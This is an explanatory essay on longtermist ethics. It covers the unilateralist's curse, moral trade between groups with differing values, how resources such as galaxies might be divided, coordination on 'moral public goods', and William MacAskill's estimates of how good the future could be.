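People could share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This takes time, and the parties may not know who the others are. If the disputed action is to publish dangerous information, sharing the evidence may cause the harm they are trying to avoid. People may still disagree after hearing everything.

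Each person could instead correct for the curse privately by asking how good the action is likely to be if she is the only one who favours it. A sensible bidder at an auction makes a similar correction when she offers less than her estimate, because the highest bidder has probably overestimated. In one model, where the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a person should act only if her estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two potential actors, and only if it exceeds 1 when there are four. This requires no communication, but people can rarely put such numbers on a moral question or do the calculation.

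The third way is for people to keep their own opinions but defer to the group when they act. They might obey existing laws, hold a vote, or act only if they think a majority would agree. In 1974, American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the pause held until they agreed on guidelines the following year. But laws can be biased, and national laws leave each country free to act alone. It is also unclear who should vote. If only those able to act can vote, this excludes people who never acquired the ability because they thought the action wrong, as well as the millions of people the action might affect.

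The most serious drawback of conformity is that it would also stop people who are right when most others are wrong. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that, judging by history, universal conformity to the principle might not have made things better. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats the acknowledgment as a concession that the historical record doesn't support the principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember rebels' successes better than their failures, and that people in the past may have deferred to authority too much for other reasons, so that the curse did some good by counteracting that deference.

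The objection is especially strong if the correct moral view is strange and only a few people hold it. A majority that can stop anyone from acting alone can also stop that minority from using its own resources well, and on a linear view this could lose nearly all value. It would be better to require agreement only for acts that affect everyone, such as starting a war or creating beings who might suffer, and otherwise let people use their own shares as they choose.

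Even acts that affect everyone may not need majority support. If 100 people each have an independent 1% chance of mistakenly favouring a harmful act, the chance that at least two of them do is 26%, and the chance that at least five do is 0.3%. Requiring five supporters for any such act would therefore remove nearly all of the danger while still allowing a small minority to act. The rule would fail if all five made the same mistake for the same reason, and it would have stopped Ellsberg unless he found four others who agreed.

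## Whether trade lets a minority be enough

People who are free to use their resources as they choose can also trade them. A minority with accurate moral views might pay others to make the future better by its standards, and so achieve much more than its share of resources would suggest.

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In its first example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty, but eats meat because it is a little more convenient. They agree that Paul will give up meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to his cause. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other cares about a great deal, and both think the world is better for it, though neither has changed the other's mind.

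Direct opponents can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The two gifts would cancel out, so they give the money to Oxfam instead, a charity they both support.

Forethought hopes for something similar on a much larger scale. Under *partial AM-convergence*, only a minority of people, weighted by power, reach the correct moral view and are motivated to act on it. This minority could be as small as one person in a million. How good the future is then depends on what the minority can get from everyone else.

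### One galaxy for the majority

In Forethought's main example, most people think a common-sense utopia achieves nearly all possible value, while a small group are total utilitarians. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach. Both groups get almost everything they could want.

Suppose everyone starts with an equal claim on the 20 billion reachable galaxies, and utilitarians are 1% of the population. Without trade, they control 200 million galaxies, so by their standards the future is worth about 0.01. If they trade their claim on the Milky Way for the majority's claims on everything else, they lose one 20-billionth of the achievable value. If they are one in a million, they start with 20,000 galaxies and could end up in the same position. A millionth of all resources could be enough for a near-best future on a view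 that would otherwise require nine-tenths of them.

The majority could accept a tiny claim on the Milky Way in exchange for the rest of the universe, because it doesn't much value what it gives up. The utilitarians could also offer more. Forethought expects groups to differ in how soon they want resources, where they want them, and how much risk they accept. Someone who wants to help people alive today might sell a distant galaxy for wealth she can use now, and someone who dislikes risk might sell one that aliens may already have settled. Advanced AI could find these trades and write contracts that nobody can break.

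The arrangement works whichever group is right. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill suggested that each side of such a deal might get 99.99% of what it would want if it controlled everything, so society wouldn't have to choose between them.

Trade works only if the majority doesn't mind what happens in the other galaxies. If most people find the idea of endless tiny blissful minds repugnant, they may refuse to sell.

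Trade can also reduce bad things. MacAskill thinks that with better ways of making agreements, people who care about animals could probably pay to end factory farming, though perhaps not all farming. Meat eaters don't want the suffering for its own sake, so they might accept a small payment to give it up. But Ord points out that if Victoria pays Paul to give up meat, she must trust both that he will keep his promise and that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway. An unbreakable contract solves only the first problem. People might even start eating meat to be paid to stop, which at its worst becomes extortion.

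### When both sides want every galaxy

Dividing up the universe works much less well if both groups hold linear views, since each loses value with every galaxy it gives up. They might still want to use the same galaxies in a way that suits them both. Forethought calls two views "resource-compatible" if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. For example, hedonists who care only about bliss and a group that cares mainly about wisdom could create a "hybrid good", such as beings who are both very blissful and very wise.

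If two groups with different linear views have equal resources and neither values what the other would do alone, each gets half the value it would get by controlling all the resources. Trade can at most double that, even if the groups find a hybrid use of resources that is perfect on both views. For both groups to gain from trade, the hybrid must be more than half as good as the best use of resources on each view.

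A smaller group can gain proportionally more from trade. Suppose accurate agents hold 10% of resources, everyone else shares a single mistaken view, and each view rates a hybrid use of resources 80% as good as its own best use. The minority could offer to let the majority use half the universe as it likes if the other half goes to the hybrid. The majority then gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, the same as before, while the minority gets 0.4 instead of 0.1. The table shows the smallest accurate share that could be enough if the minority gets the best terms the majority would accept.

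| Value of the hybrid on both views | Accurate share, mostly great | Accurate share, near-best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 50% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 33% | 85% |
| 0.8 | 13% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 0.9% |

So a very good hybrid would make a small minority enough, but MacAskill doubts that such a hybrid usually exists. If two utilitarians disagree about what is best, as Ada and Ben do, he guesses that no single life would have more than half the value of the best life on both views. His guess depends on the fat-tail premise. If that premise is wrong, trade between linear views is much more promising.

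People with similar views may have the least to offer each other. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both think worship matters most, but they worship different gods. Claudia cares mainly about the environment. Nobody can worship both gods at once, but either believer could probably make a deal with Claudia.

If linear views can't share resources, the accurate minority's prospects depend on how many other people want every galaxy. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the population overall. Few people today care what happens on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists.

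Suppose everyone else sells their distant galaxies cheaply, and the people with linear preferences have equal holdings and gain nothing from trading with one another. If one person in a hundred is an altruist (N = 100), altruists end up with 10% of the resources and achieve 10% of the possible value. They would have to be one person in 20 to achieve half the value, and about one in 11 to achieve a near-best future. A minority of one in a million would achieve only a hundred-thousandth of the possible value.

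This is still a tenfold improvement on having no trade, but it rests on generous assumptions. One is that only a tenth of people have linear preferences, which the guess implies if all altruists have them. Forethought warns that the proportion could be much higher, because reflection may lead more people to linear views and very rich people may run out of other things to want. If half of all people had linear preferences, one altruist in a hundred would achieve 2% of the value instead of 10%.

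The calculation also treats every altruist as morally right. If altruists split into ten equal camps, each of which sees no value in the others' ideals, the camp that is right gets only a tenth of what altruists hold in total.

### Many people who care a little

Another kind of trade works best when people have linear preferences. In *Moral public goods*, Paul Christiano imagines a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants, cares as much about herself as about all the peasants together, and has welfare that rises with the logarithm of her income. A coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but the noble cares a million times less about each peasant than about herself, so giving the coin away is worth only a hundredth as much to her as keeping it. But if all thousand nobles each give a coin, the gifts together are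 worth ten times as much to her as the coin she gives up. So she could sensibly support a tax on nobles even though she would never donate.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Tom Davidson, MacAskill and Mia Taylor, applies this idea to the long-term future. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of herself, which nobody else values, or with "consensium", the paper's name for something everyone values, such as civilisations of flourishing people. Each person values simulations of herself a thousand times as much as the same amount of consensium, so without an agreement nobody produces any consensium. If they all agree to produce it, each gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much to her, which is a thousand times better for her than one galaxy of herself.

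A second example has ten billion people, $100 trillion, and three things to buy at a dollar a unit. Each person's utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where x is her spending on basics such as food and shelter, y is her spending on simulations of herself, and g is everyone's total spending on consensium.

| Who decides | Basics | Simulations of themselves | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with all the money | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
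| Ten billion people who don't coordinate | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A dollar spent on simulations adds 0.025 to a person's utility, while a dollar she alone spends on consensium adds five billion times less. But if ten billion people agree to match her dollar, consensium adds 0.05, twice as much as the simulations. She then also cuts her spending on basics from $400 to $100. With fewer than five billion people in the agreement, she would buy no consensium.

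In the trade over the galaxies, a few people who value the right thing have to care enough to devote most of their resources to it, whereas here a very large number of people have to value the right thing, but each can care about it very little. Forethought previously worried that people might agree about what is good and still spend their money on themselves or on competing for status. That matters much less if they can coordinate.

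However, a large share of the galaxy owners must still value the right thing. If only 1% of the million owners do, those 10,000 people can still gain by agreeing among themselves, because there are more than a thousand of them. But they have only 10,000 galaxies to contribute, so on a linear view they achieve 1% of the possible value. Such an agreement makes a weak concern for the good as effective as a strong one, but it doesn't bring in resources from people with no such concern.

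### Keeping people in the agreement

Each person would like everyone else to produce consensium while she fills her own galaxy with copies of herself. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs would remove this temptation, but one stubborn or confused person could stop the project. If only 90% of people need to sign, each person may hope that enough others will.

Forethought calculated how often such a contract would succeed if everyone decided at the same time. With 1,000 people who value consensium 1% as much as their private good, the contract succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value consensium 0.001% as much as their private good, the contract succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts, even though each person would get $900 of benefit for every dollar she paid.

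Advanced technology could make this worse. Someone who expects to be asked for a contribution could alter her own mind to stop caring about consensium. Nobody could then offer her a deal she would accept, and she would keep her galaxy while others contributed to what she used to value. If everyone did this, nobody would want consensium anymore. Forethought hasn't found a voluntary scheme that reliably solves these problems, so it favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax people to pay for shared goods.

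A stranger solution, *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, needs no government. If the universe is large enough, it may contain vast numbers of beings who reason much as we do, and a person can treat her own choice as evidence about what they will choose. If she fills her galaxy with copies of herself, they probably fill theirs with copies of themselves, which are worthless to her. She can expect to do better by producing something they all value, since they probably produce it too. She can't free-ride, because deciding to would be evidence that the others will too. Even a dictator would therefore have a reason to produce things the others also value. This works only if people accept a decision theory on which such evidence is a reason to act, and if enough of those distant beings share some of their values.

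### Whether people would respond

The results also depend on people's preferences. When people today learn that some charities achieve far more per dollar than others, they rarely give a larger share of their income. If future people likewise spend a fixed fraction of their income on shared goods whatever the price, coordination makes no difference.

For some preferences, spreading power reduces spending on the shared good. Suppose there are 10,000 galaxies and nobody wants more than one for herself. A dictator would keep one and give 9,999 to the shared good. If a thousand people shared power, and each cared so little about the shared good that she insisted on her own galaxy first, only 9,000 would be left. Forethought found that coordination never reduced spending on shared goods for any kind of preference it checked, but it is unsure which kinds people will have.

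### What the money would buy

The value of even perfect coordination depends on what people coordinate on. People might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, which would be worse than spending their money on themselves. Or they might leave large parts of space as nature reserves, which have no value on some views.

They might also choose something less widely valued than consensium. If a nationalist values benefits to her nation a hundred times as much, she would rather make an agreement with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide, because it gives her ten times as much of what she wants. And an agreement among humans might favour minds like ours even if other minds could be happier with the same resources.

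MacAskill worries that the good most civilisations share will be valuable only as a means to other things. Nearly every society needs knowledge, survival and a growing population, and people tend to start valuing useful things for their own sake. If only conscious happiness matters in itself, a universe devoted to knowledge would be "a terrible shame", as he told 80,000 Hours.

Ord makes a related point about moral trade in general. The parties expect it to improve the world by their own standards, but those standards may be wrong. He thinks trade is unlikely to make things worse overall, because people's moral views probably cluster near the truth. Even if he is right, on a fussy view, trade between people who are only near the truth may still achieve little of the possible value.

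A government that taxes everyone can also take resources from people who would have used them better. Suppose accurate agents hold 10% of all resources and everyone else would produce nothing of value. If the government spends nearly everything on a shared good that is half as valuable as the best use, the value of the future rises from 0.1 to about 0.5. If the shared good is only a twentieth as valuable as the best use, the value of the future falls to about 0.05.

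### What a majority can forbid

A majority might also ban what a minority values most. MacAskill suggests that, from a hedonist's point of view, MDMA and psychedelics may be the best goods money can buy, yet many rich countries have criminalised them. A future majority might similarly outlaw the blissful states that utilitarians want to create.

Owning nearly all the galaxies would then help little. If utilitarians acquired 90% of them, but the best legal use was only a hundredth as good as the banned one, the galaxies would yield 0.009 of the achievable value instead of 0.9. The majority could impose such a ban without hostility, simply because it finds the practice distasteful and has no idea how much others value it. Because the majority would lose little by lifting the ban, the minority might be able to buy an exemption, but only if the law allowed such trades.

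This is a problem for Forethought's proposals. A government strong enough to make people pay for a shared good could also enforce such a ban. Dividing the universe among groups that leave each other alone would protect the minority, but it would make large agreements on shared goods harder to enforce.

Concentrated power poses the opposite problem. A small ruling group may not include anyone who is right, and then nobody would bargain for the best goods.

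The timing of the bargain also matters. Forethought points out that many people might settle for a comfortable life if they negotiated today, because that is still what they want most. Once they are all extremely rich, their remaining wants may be linear and much harder to satisfy. An early agreement could therefore leave more galaxies for an accurate minority, provided the minority already knows enough about what is valuable to ask for the right things.

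### MacAskill's changing estimate

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. Forethought reports that he raised this to nearly 10% after encountering some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after studying them more closely. He was most encouraged by the possibility that a minority would converge on the correct view and then trade with everyone else. His reasons for not being more optimistic include linear competitors, threats and bans on valuable goods.

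On the 10-in-N guess, altruists who all agreed with one another would achieve a value between 5% and 10% if they made up between one in 200 and one in 100 of the population. But the 5% to 10% estimate is an average over many possible futures. It could mean that the future will almost certainly achieve about a tenth of its potential, or that it has about one chance in ten of being close to the best and will otherwise be worth very little. MacAskill also sets aside "s-risks", risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, and calls this "a big caveat". On views that give suffering much more weight than happiness, including those risks could easily make the expected value negative.

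He published these figures in 2025, before the paper on moral public goods. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, thought that evidential cooperation could motivate almost any agent able to understand it to spend enormous resources on the common good. But Wiblin almost wanted to stop thinking about it, in case another consideration turned a very good conclusion into a terrible one. MacAskill said the idea had made him more optimistic about the future, but he still wouldn't give much weight to an argument that depends on which decision theory future people accept and what they believe about the cosmos.
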